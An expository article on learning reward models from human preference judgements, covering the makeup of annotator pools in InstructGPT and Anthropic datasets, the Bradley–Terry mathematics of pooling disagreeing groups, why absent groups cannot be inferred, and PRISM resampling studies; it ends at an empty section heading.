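# Learning Human Values from a Narrow Pool of Judgements: Missing People, Missing Answers and Unfamiliar Experiences

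## How a value model is learned from people's judgements

A value model is a function that scores outcomes or outputs by how good people judge them to be. AI developers use one when they cannot state what they want as a rule. Nobody has a formula for a tactful reply or a clear explanation, but most people can compare two and pick the better one. Developers therefore collect many such choices and fit a function to them. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the function takes a prompt (what the user typed) and a response, and returns one number. Engineers call this kind of value model a reward model and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

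The people who make the choices are called annotators, and a dataset's annotators form its pool. Once trained, the reward model takes their place and scores new responses for other users, so gaps in what the annotators judged can carry over into the finished system.

### From choices to a trained system

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail the procedure OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. Annotators first wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's responses (the candidate responses) from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records which response a person preferred. The prompts, candidate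 responses and choices together make up a preference dataset.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It holds that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the reward model gives response A a score of 1.35 and response B a score of 0.50. The gap is 0.85, and $e^{-0.85}$ is about 0.43, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.43), or about 70%. With equal scores it would be 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

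Fitting penalises bad predictions by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model gives A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, the penalty is about 0.36 when the annotator picks A and about 1.21 when the annotator picks B. In the second case, the fitting procedure pulls the two scores towards each other. Over many choices, the scores settle where predicted and actual frequencies agree as closely as possible, so if 70 of 100 annotators choose A, its score should end up about 0.85 above B's.

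Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, checked this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models predicted the frequencies very well when trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and were slightly under-confident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the researchers trusted the scores only for users whom the annotators represent well.

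The formula is part of a broader model of human choice, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is how much the person values the option and $\beta$ is how reliably they act on it. At $\beta = 0$ choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person becomes nearly certain to pick the option they value most. Comparisons reveal only the product $\beta U$, so a gap of 0.85 could come from people with a strong preference who answer carelessly or from people with a slight preference who answer carefully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that, besides choosing noisily, people depart from their interests in systematic ways, for instance when the framing of a question sways them, and that they build their preferences out of reasons and values that a single number leaves out. If that is right, a reward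 model could predict every choice and still miss part of what people care about.

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the new model differed too much from the earlier one trained only to imitate annotators, because optimizing too hard for a score tends to produce responses that score well without being good. InstructGPT produced 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts at this stage, and the reward model scored them without any annotator ranking them.

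Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, to make the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It learns from the same kind of comparisons as RLHF, so almost every question about RLHF annotators also applies to DPO, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

### What can be missing

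If a company trains a cooking assistant this way, its data can have four kinds of gap. If the *people* in the pool include nobody who keeps halal, a sauce with a splash of wine in it will win comparisons that it would lose in many kitchens. If the *candidate responses* are only ever two pasta recipes, annotators who want a quick supper cannot show that they would rather have had an omelette, however carefully they choose. The *prompts* may include many questions about dinner parties and none about a baby's first solid food. Annotators may also lack the relevant *experience*. When a user who has lost the sense of smell asks for a meal that is still worth eating, annotators who have always been able to smell can compare two suggestions, but they are guessing.

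These gaps need different fixes. A thousand more annotators would provide no judgements of the omelette if they all compared the same two pasta recipes. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, points out that the chosen answer in a comparison was only preferred to the alternatives shown, and is often not correct in any absolute sense.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested their reward models on two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent but contained errors, and the reward models scored it much higher. Bai and colleagues think the models may have failed because people wrote both answers, while the training data contained only responses from language models.

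InstructGPT's prompts were also narrow. About 96% were in English, and most came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which Ouyang and colleagues say biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks.

People and experiences are the easiest of the four to confuse, since adding people to a pool usually adds experiences too. But a sample is representative only on the characteristics that the recruiters checked. A pool can match a country on age, sex and region and still contain nobody who has lost their sense of smell, emigrated, or nursed a dying parent.

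### How small the pools have been

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Only 19 of them answered a voluntary survey, so the group's make-up is only partly known. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or three or four people each. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

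OpenAI also screened candidates for the team by comparing their judgements with those of its own researchers. It looked for roughly 75% agreement, both on which texts were sensitive and on which of several responses was best. It kept the team small so that researchers could talk to everyone. To save money, it had only one person judge most comparisons, so nobody can see where a second annotator would have disagreed. Where OpenAI did measure agreement, two annotators from the team made the same choice about 73% of the time.

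Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the result depended on these particular annotators. They hired a second set who had contributed no training data, and these annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. They also split the original annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy in predicting annotators' preferences fell from 72.4% on the groups in training to 69.6% on the group left out. This small drop is evidence against the idea that the reward model had merely memorised individual tastes. But the second set of annotators came from the same two suppliers as the first, and the five groups all came from one team, so these tests are little guide to the preferences of people whom those suppliers would never have reached.

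Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data came mostly from workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for piecework, with others from Upwork. The demographic table lists 115 "general" workers, but that number overstates the breadth of the data, because those workers contributed irregularly and mainly did red-teaming, which means provoking the model into harmful answers and marking the worse one. A separate group of 28 "select" workers got the steady, high-priority work. At an early stage, the researchers found that roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. Of the 115 general workers, 94 were White and one was Hispanic. None of the 28 select workers was over 54.

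Bai and colleagues picked workers whose conversations with the model were varied and well written, guessing that such people would also judge well, rather than screening for agreement as OpenAI had. They let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers and the workers later turned out to agree on only about 63% of choices, where chance would give 50%.

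Other projects of the time drew on similar groups of people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, reports survey answers from 21 annotators, who were more likely to be White and American. Google used 116 people to judge the safety of its dialogue system, and *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that these crowdworkers, too many of whom were aged 25 to 34, may not reflect the system's users.

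### What developers publish now

The developers described those pools, so others can criticise them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, reports the InstructGPT demographics but finds no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

Lambert gives the fullest public account of practice in 2026. Developers mostly buy preference data from specialist vendors, whose professional workers produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around half a million dollars. Demand exceeds supply, and the default contract often forbids the buyer from releasing the data. Some companies also show their own users two responses and record which they pick, though outsiders cannot always tell whether those choices are used for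 training or only for evaluation.

Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many judgements now come from labelling models, which are language models that pick the preferred response in a person's place. Companies have not published what share still comes from people in their latest systems. Some research projects, including PRISM and Community Alignment, have aimed to recruit more widely, but the public record doesn't show whether the commercial pools have widened since 2022. Those pools surely include more people now, given the sums involved, but the Anthropic figures show that a higher headcount may not make a pool much broader.

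### What annotators are for

Coyne argues that a pool can only be too narrow for a particular purpose, and that developers seldom say what theirs is, so it is premature to call all of these pools defective. He distinguishes three purposes.

On the *extension* account, annotators stand in for the designers, who have views about good responses but no time to judge a hundred thousand of them. The right annotators are then the ones who would choose as the designers would, and a developer has good reason to drop those who would choose differently. One would therefore expect the pool to resemble the designers, and Coyne thinks complaints about its lack of diversity are misplaced.

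On the *evidence* account, annotators tell the designers something new, and the right pool depends on what the evidence is about. Judging whether a medicine dose is correct requires expertise. To learn what a community finds offensive, designers need a pool that mirrors the community or, less reliably, one made up of people who are unusually good at understanding it. On whether a response would do harm, Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given situation often know things about it that outsiders do not. This calls for a wide range of people, and their proportions in the pool matter less.

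On the *authority* account, annotators have a say because of who they are, whether or not they judge well. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". No single annotator has that standing, but a group could acquire it if its members were a random sample that together represented the public, and if the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Screening them for agreement with the company would make the group unrepresentative.

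Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, with good reason, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. By that standard, relying on 40 screened contractors is not a serious problem. But the same researchers told annotators to work out what the user had wanted, and suggested that when a text mostly affects a minority, the judgements of annotators from that minority should perhaps count for more. Coyne also allows that designers may prefer whatever some other group prefers, in which case the pool of annotators should suit that group. If OpenAI's designers wanted a model that served its users, then choosing a pool unlike those users was a fault even on the extension account.

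He classes Anthropic's data as evidence, because the researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. But twenty people did most of the work, which is too few to make a crowd, and a group that is mostly White and mostly under 55 is likely to miss some of the harms that fall on others. The project's stated goal was to test a training technique, and almost any consistent pool would have worked for that. The narrow pool becomes a problem when a company sells a system that it trained on judgements like these.

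None of the early pools comes close to meeting the authority account, which Coyne favours for politically controversial matters, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election. He would leave the chatbot's tone of voice mainly to the designers, and he recommends separate pools for different kinds of question. He admits that this would be more expensive than current practice. It also leaves open how to weigh conflicting answers against each other.

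The accounts differ on missing experiences even where both ask for a broad pool. Suppose one person in a thousand has had a particular experience. A random sample of 115 people has about an 11% chance of including any of them, and its claim to represent the public is no weaker if it includes none. A developer who wanted evidence about that experience would have to recruit those people deliberately.

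## What the mathematics says about a mixed or incomplete pool

A narrow pool can give a value model the wrong scores in three ways. The pool may contain the right kinds of people in the wrong proportions. It may contain people who disagree, whose choices the fitting procedure then blends into one score. Or it may contain nobody who could have made the relevant judgement. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how large each error can be, and one example can illustrate all three.

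Take the cooking assistant again, and suppose it has two answers to a request for a pasta sauce. Response A contains a splash of white wine, and response B uses stock instead. Three quarters of the users (group 1) mildly prefer the wine and choose A 70% of the time. The other quarter (group 2) keep halal and choose A 1% of the time, when they miss the word "wine" among the ingredients. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the gap in scores that goes with a probability $p$ of choosing A:

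$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A developer who fitted a separate reward model to each group would find a gap of +0.847 for group 1 and −4.595 for group 2.

### Wrong proportions

Usually there is only one reward model, and it has no information about which group an annotator belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, because it affects the judgements but is not an input to the model. The model can only learn how often the annotators as a whole choose A. If the pool mirrors the users, that probability is

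$$0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.5275$$

and the fitted gap is +0.11, so A narrowly wins. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove the general version. With unlimited data, the fit aims at the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how many of the judgements each group supplies. A group's share of the population has no effect except through its share of the judgements.

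| Group 2's share of the judgements | Chance that a judgement favours A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (as among the users) | 52.75% | +0.11 |
| 10% | 63.10% | +0.54 |
| 5% | 66.55% | +0.69 |
| 1% | 69.31% | +0.81 |
| 0% | 70.00% | +0.85 |

As group 2's share of the pool shrinks, the reward model favours the wine more strongly, although no user has changed their mind. The bottom two rows are almost the same, so someone looking only at the scores would struggle to tell a pool with a few halal-keepers from a pool with none. But a developer who knows each group's true share and which group each person belongs to can bring the gap back to +0.11 by counting group 2's judgements more heavily in any row except the last, which has no judgements from group 2.

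### Averaging people who disagree

Even with perfect proportions, the reward model recommends the wine. Averaging the two groups' own gaps gives the opposite answer:

$$0.75 \times 0.847 + 0.25 \times (-4.595) = -0.51$$

The two calculations differ because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. If group 2 chose A once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred, its gap would widen from −4.6 to −6.9, but the pooled probability would fall by only about a fifth of a percentage point. A nearly absolute objection therefore counts for hardly more than a firm one in the pooled fit. The pooled fit favours B only once group 2 supplies 29% of the judgements, whereas the average of the gaps favours B once group 2 makes up 16% of the population. Group 2's true share is 25%, so the pooled fit favours A and the average favours B.

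In a pool with 5% from group 2, the reward model is 1.20 away from the average of the gaps. Wrong proportions account for 0.58 of that, which is all that reweighting can correct, and averaging accounts for the other 0.62.

The average of the gaps may not be the right target, though. Using it assumes that gaps are comparable between people, so that a gap of one means the same amount of value to each of them. Choices alone can't establish this, because they don't separate how much people value something from how reliably they act on it. Suppose members of group 2 have the opposite preference about the wine to members of group 1 and hold it exactly as strongly, but check ingredients 5.4 times as reliably. The data would be the same, but the average gap in what people actually value would be +0.42, in favour of A.

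*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains formally why people's choices alone can't determine the scale of the scores if the noise in those choices may vary. Multiplying all the scores and all the noise by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by assuming a fixed amount of noise. The paper instead proposes also asking whether each response clears two fixed thresholds of quality.

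The average is also very sensitive to slips. If group 2 chose A more than about 7% of the time, the average of the gaps would favour A too. Whether the assistant should recommend wine would then depend on how carefully people read ingredient lists, which seems a poor basis for the decision. A supporter of the pooled fit could add that counting each judgement once is a respectable rule, and that a group shouldn't gain influence by holding its views more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues partly agree, warning that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But their own example supports the other side. A chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot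 mention the grant less, which does the minority a great deal of harm to spare the majority a small annoyance.

Developers who want to rank options by average value can't reliably do so from comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with two imaginary populations. In both, everyone gives option $a$ a value of 0. In one population, half the people value $b$ at +3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In the other, half value it at +1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half of each population chooses $b$, so the two produce identical data. Any method that ranks $b$ correctly for one population must therefore rank it wrongly for the other, even with unlimited judgements from everybody.

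### What changes with a third response

The annotators now also compare A and B with a third response, C, a wine sauce with far too much salt. Group 1 chooses A over C 95% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Group 2 chooses B over C 99% of the time and picks at random between A and C, since both contain wine. In a pool with the right proportions, A beats C in 83.75% of judgements and B beats C in 92.25%.

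A now wins 68.25% of its comparisons and B wins 69.75%, averaged over each option's two rivals. If every pair appears equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.05 higher than A's. Nobody has changed their opinion about A and B, and A still beats each of its rivals head to head.

The average just computed is called the *Borda count*, after a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats on each voter's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning always gives a higher score to a response with a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited judgements, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a scoring function that can give any response any score.

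The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the result, the best-fitting scores satisfy this equation for every response $a$:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } c)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for $a$ against each rival, and the right side adds up $a$'s actual win rates. Suppose B's actual total is higher than A's but its score is not. The model would then predict that B does no better than A against any third response and wins at most half of its comparisons with A, so B's predicted total would be no higher than A's. This is impossible, because the equation makes each response's predicted total equal to its actual total. B's score must therefore be higher than A's.

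Real reward models only approximate these conditions, because data are finite and a neural network tends to give similar scores to similar texts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains without a separate reward model, also orders responses by Borda count, calculated against whichever alternatives the developer sampled.

Voting theorists have long known this rule's weaknesses. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the rejection of such winners among the faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Voters can also gain by misreporting their views. If members of group 1 pretended to like the salty sauce more than they do, choosing B over it 80% of the time instead of 90%, B's average would fall to 66% and A would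 win again.

The rule can go wrong even when no majority outvotes people with stronger feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options whose average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. In each pair, most people choose the option with the higher average. The first option beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. The second option still gets the highest score, because its large margin over the third outweighs its narrow loss to the first.

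They also give a condition under which the learned order matches the order of average values. People's departures from the average must be independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on its shape. Random carelessness may come close to this, but a dietary rule doesn't, because it affects every sauce with wine in it and no others.

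*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the shortfall as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers. Suppose people choose wrongly 1% of the time even when the difference matters most to them, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6, the same as group 2's. Nash learning, which treats training as a game between two players, then guarantees a ratio of about 2.34, or roughly 43% of the best achievable average. The results for RLHF are more negative, and how bad its ratio is is still an open question. *Distortion of AI Alignment* also notes that a high average would not be enough for a varied population, because it can hide very unequal treatment.

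### Why one reward model cannot suit two groups

Any single score for each sauce has to put one of them first, so it has to contradict one of the two groups. Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into what they call an impossibility result, with a lower limit on how far a pooled reward model must be from a group's own:

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of weights that the pooled reward model puts on the features of a response, and $\phi_u$ is the list that would suit group $u$. The group supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the judgements, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is by how much further it is from a reference group than any third group is.

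With only two groups, $\epsilon$ for group 2 is the difference between 70% and 1%, or 0.69. Multiplying by $1-0.25$ gives 0.5175, which is exactly the distance between the pooled probability of 52.75% and group 2's own 1%. The corresponding figure for group 1 is 0.1725, so the pooled probability is three times as far from the smaller group's own probability as from the larger group's. If group 2 supplies only 5% of the judgements, its figure rises to 0.6555.

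The proof has three steps. First, the pooled fit reproduces the weighted average of the groups' choices, so its predictions differ from those of a distinctive group. Second, choice probabilities change at a limited rate as the weights change, so a given difference in predictions requires some minimum difference in weights. Third, a language model that maximises the wrong weights does worse by the group's own standard than a model trained for that group alone.

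The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a single group that stands out as the most distant. The last step also requires every response to keep some minimum probability, and the guaranteed loss falls to zero if some features duplicate others. In that step, the published bound mistakenly leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared, although the loss depends on the square of the distance between the weights. For group 2, squaring the term changes it from 0.5175 to 0.27, which roughly halves the guaranteed loss. The guaranteed loss is still above zero, so the conclusion holds in a weaker form.

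The "impossibility" result is narrower than it sounds. The theorem compares the pooled system with one tailored to a single group, and the compromise does worse, as expected. It shows that collecting more judgements in the same proportions will not close the gap between the two systems. It doesn't show that some other single model would be a better compromise than the pooled reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the experiment using the language model GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. One simulated group preferred answers that an elementary-school pupil could follow, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the choices of one with 67% accuracy and of the other with 70%. At two to one, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, which is close to chance.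 At ten to one, accuracy for the minority was 42%. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurred between equal groups and two to one, which suggests that being outvoted at all matters more than the margin. Real groups are seldom this opposed, so the experiment is best read as an extreme case.

### How many people and questions are enough

These results assume unlimited data. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks how well a finite sample can stand in for a population. Qiu treats a preference dataset as a random sample of pairs, each made up of one person and one issue, such as "wine or stock?". A candidate model does well if its answers match many people's choices on many issues. For issues with two possible answers, Qiu shows that every candidate's match rate in the sample is within $\epsilon$ of its match rate in the population, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once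 the number of pairs reaches

$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

In this formula $\epsilon$ is an error rate, unrelated to the distinctiveness of a group above, and $c$ is a constant. $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the flexibility of the candidate models as the largest number of issues on which they could, between them, give every possible combination of answers. Halving the error takes at least four times as many judgements, and flexible models need more because they can fit the quirks of a sample. With enough judgements, the candidate that matches the most of them has a match rate within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible.

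This is encouraging, but the standard is matching people's choices, regardless of how much they care, so in the example it would select the wine. The guarantee also requires drawing people at random from the population and issues at random from everything that matters. Collecting more answers from the same 40 OpenAI contractors therefore doesn't count as drawing more people from the public.

Suppose a developer avoids the bias of hiring sites by recruiting 40 of the cooking assistant's users at random and giving them equal amounts of work. Group 2 would need 12 of the 40 places to make the pooled fit favour B, and it would get at least 12 by chance in about 28% of such pools. Asking the same 40 people thousands more questions would not reduce this risk. With 1,500 people, the risk falls below one in a thousand.

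For issues with three or more possible answers, Qiu proves a theorem similar to Arrow's, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu's conditions are that a rule should respect a unanimous preference, ignore opinions about C when it ranks A against B, and settle on an order whenever people are not evenly split. If any ranking is possible, no rule can meet all three conditions for every population. Replacing the Borda count could therefore fix the problem with the salty sauce only by creating a different problem.

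A big dataset can also hide how little a developer knows about a particular group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines reward models fitted to one group at a time, using an error bound that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of judgements from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 judgements, a group with a 5% share has 500 and a group with a 25% share has 2,500, so the bound is about 2.2 times as wide for the smaller group. The bound is also tight only for the kinds of difference that the group's comparisons covered, so a developer with 500 judgements about desserts still wouldn't know which wines the group prefers.

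### Why more data cannot make up for absence

When a group has made no judgements, or none of the relevant kind, the bound no longer limits anything. The reason is more basic than a shortage of data, and the argument needs no particular model of choice:

1. Imagine two populations whose members would answer every comparison that the pool makes in the same way, with the same probabilities.
2. The dataset consists only of answers to those comparisons, so it is exactly as likely to come from one population as from the other.
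3. A fitting method works out its scores from the dataset. It therefore treats the two populations alike.
4. The populations differ on some comparison that the pool never makes. Scores that are right about it for one population are wrong for the other.

Suppose the pool contains only members of group 1. The missing quarter of users might like wine as much as everyone else does, or they might keep halal. Either way, the annotators choose A 70% of the time and the reward model gives A a lead of 0.85. That lead is correct if the missing users like wine, but if they keep halal, the pooled figure should be +0.11 and the average of the gaps should be −0.51.

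More judgements from group 1 would only make the 70% estimate more precise. Adding a prior belief about the missing users doesn't help either. A developer who starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely will still think so after a million judgements, because each judgement is equally probable in both.

When the data fit two answers equally well, choosing between them requires knowledge or an assumption from outside the data. Anyone familiar with Islamic dietary rules would guess correctly about the sauce, but that knowledge did not come from the annotators. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that groups share underlying traits, so that everyone's judgements help to estimate what each group values. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that an annotator's valuation can change only at a limited rate as responses become less alike. Both assumptions are sensible in many cases, but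 the recipes with wine and with stock may differ by a single word, and that word is decisive for group 2. A neural network always has some assumption of this kind built in, and its score for the missing case looks just like its other scores.

The same problem can arise with no people missing. Suppose annotators compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes. Adding ten to the score of every poem would not change the predicted result of any of these comparisons, so the data cannot show whether a given poem is better than a given recipe. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition that Bradley–Terry scores are determined, apart from a constant added to all of them, only if comparisons link all the items together.

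Even the comparisons that people do make may not be enough to determine their values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who sometimes pay little attention and fall back on a default, such as the option on the left. If the defaults can take any form, every possible set of values is compatible with the data. Group 1's apparent mild preference for wine, for instance, could just reflect a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. Using a bigger network, adding a prior or collecting more judgements of the same kind would not show which values people hold.

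### The chance that a pool contains nobody who knows

How often absence occurs is easy to work out for a pool drawn at random. If a proportion $p$ of the population has had some experience, each recruit lacks it with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ recruits lack it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Size of pool | Chance of missing a 1% experience | Chance of missing a 0.1% experience |
|---|---|---|
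| 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 115 | 31% | 89% |
| 1,500 | less than one in a million | 22% |
| 3,603 | practically zero | 3% |

The two smaller sizes are those of InstructGPT's team and Anthropic's group of general workers. A developer needs about 300 recruits for a 95% chance of including at least one person with an experience that 1% of people have had, and about 3,000 if only 0.1% have had it.

There are also many different experiences to cover. If each of 100 experiences is one that 1% of people have had, a random pool of 115 people would miss about 31 of them on average. Chance would determine which ones, and you couldn't tell from the preference dataset which were missing.

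Actual pools will often do worse, because developers don't recruit at random and some experiences keep people away from this kind of work. Someone who is seriously ill, for example, is unlikely to be comparing chatbot answers for a few dollars an hour. If people with an experience shared by 1% of the population are half as likely as others to join, the chance that a pool of 115 includes none of them rises from 31% to 56%. Even if the pool includes one of them, that person makes less than 1% of the judgements when the work is evenly divided, and the table for the pasta sauce shows how little 1% changes the score.

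### Why one annotator per prompt makes matters worse

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* models a dataset this way. For each query, one randomly drawn annotator makes the choice, and the developer learns nothing about who it was.

People in the pool may still never see the prompts where their experience matters. Suppose exactly one of 115 annotators has had a certain experience, and 50 prompts concern it. If the work is divided evenly and at random, the chance that this person gets none of those prompts is 65%. If 20 of the 115 did 80% of the work, roughly as happened at one stage of Anthropic's project, and this person was not among them, the chance would be about 90%. Giving every prompt to several people makes this less likely but multiplies the cost.

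A developer also cannot tell from a single judgement whether a question is contested. Two random annotators would disagree about the wine half the time, but only about one time in ten over a response that 95% of people prefer. With one annotator per prompt, the developer sees a single choice in both cases and has to rely on the reward model to estimate which prompts divide people by pooling similar ones.

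Second opinions from different people still don't show whether the population contains two groups, because a population in which everybody chooses the wine 52.75% of the time would produce the same rate of disagreement. To tell the two populations apart, a developer has to follow the same people across several choices. Suppose annotators answer two separate questions about sauces with wine in them, and the same percentages hold for both. In the population made up of two groups, 37% of people choose the wine both times, compared with 28% in the uniform population.

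A ranking of three or more responses also links several choices by one person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that such rankings are necessary. The rankings used to train InstructGPT contained these links, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model discards them because it treats each pair in a ranking as a separate choice.

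## Resampling studies of who the annotators are

The pasta example used two invented groups. To learn how much a pool's make-up matters among real people, researchers collect judgements from a varied group, record who gave each one, and draw smaller or narrower pools from the collection. If the outcome changes from one draw to another, it depends on who the annotators are.

### The PRISM dataset

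Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In November and December 2023, participants filled in a survey about their background and values and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

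Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Sliders capture how strongly someone prefers an answer, but two people who like an answer equally may give it different scores, such as 80 and 60.

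In the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of at least 300 people to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though both samples departed from it somewhat. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to stop a few countries from dominating. All participants spoke English, and the full sample still leans White, Western and educated. Later researchers have used PRISM's prompts to test candidate responses and its ratings to score reward models.

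Since participants wrote their own prompts, the pool also affected which questions came up. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender than men did. About 11% of the links the researchers tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So a pool without older people would lack some of their questions as well as their judgements. Participants still disagreed about the answers within clusters of matching prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people all asked whether God exists.

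### Choosing a model on other people's behalf

In their third study, Kirk and colleagues tested how well a model chosen using a small group's ratings would satisfy a larger population. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a census-matched sample, found the model with the highest average score among them, and worked out how satisfied everyone in the sample would be with that model. They also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White participants, or only of people aged 45 and over. They measured satisfaction by the average score people gave the chosen model and by how often people rated it highest among the answers to their opening message. They did this for the whole sample and separately for people who were not men, people who were not White, and people under 45.

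Repeating the draws many times gives a range of outcomes for each kind of group. Smaller groups more often chose a worse model for everybody, and groups drawn from one section of the population tended to leave the others worse off. In the US sample, groups of 100 men did worse for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from everyone. For any target level of satisfaction, the mixed groups were at least as likely to reach it.

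Surprisingly, 100 White participants in the US made choices that gave the population higher average satisfaction than the choices of 100 representative participants did, but left non-White participants worse off. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would conclude that the all-White pool was better. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three quarters of a population rate model A four points above model B on average, while the other quarter rate B four points above A. The population average then favours A by two points. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, 100 people from the majority will pick B by mistake about 9% of the time, and 100 people drawn from everyone will pick it about 25% of the time. The majority's group picks the model with the higher population average more often because its members favour A by four points on average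 rather than two, and the minority therefore gets the model it prefers less often.

No choice of annotators would have led most people to prefer the same model. If the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others picked at random, a participant would rate it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

These results concern choosing among finished models, and training a reward model on each group's ratings might produce larger or smaller differences. Kirk and colleagues also drew the groups from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction they measured, so a group of 100 was a sizeable part of the population it was choosing for. This probably makes its choices look a little safer than they would be for the whole country.

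### How far the rankings move

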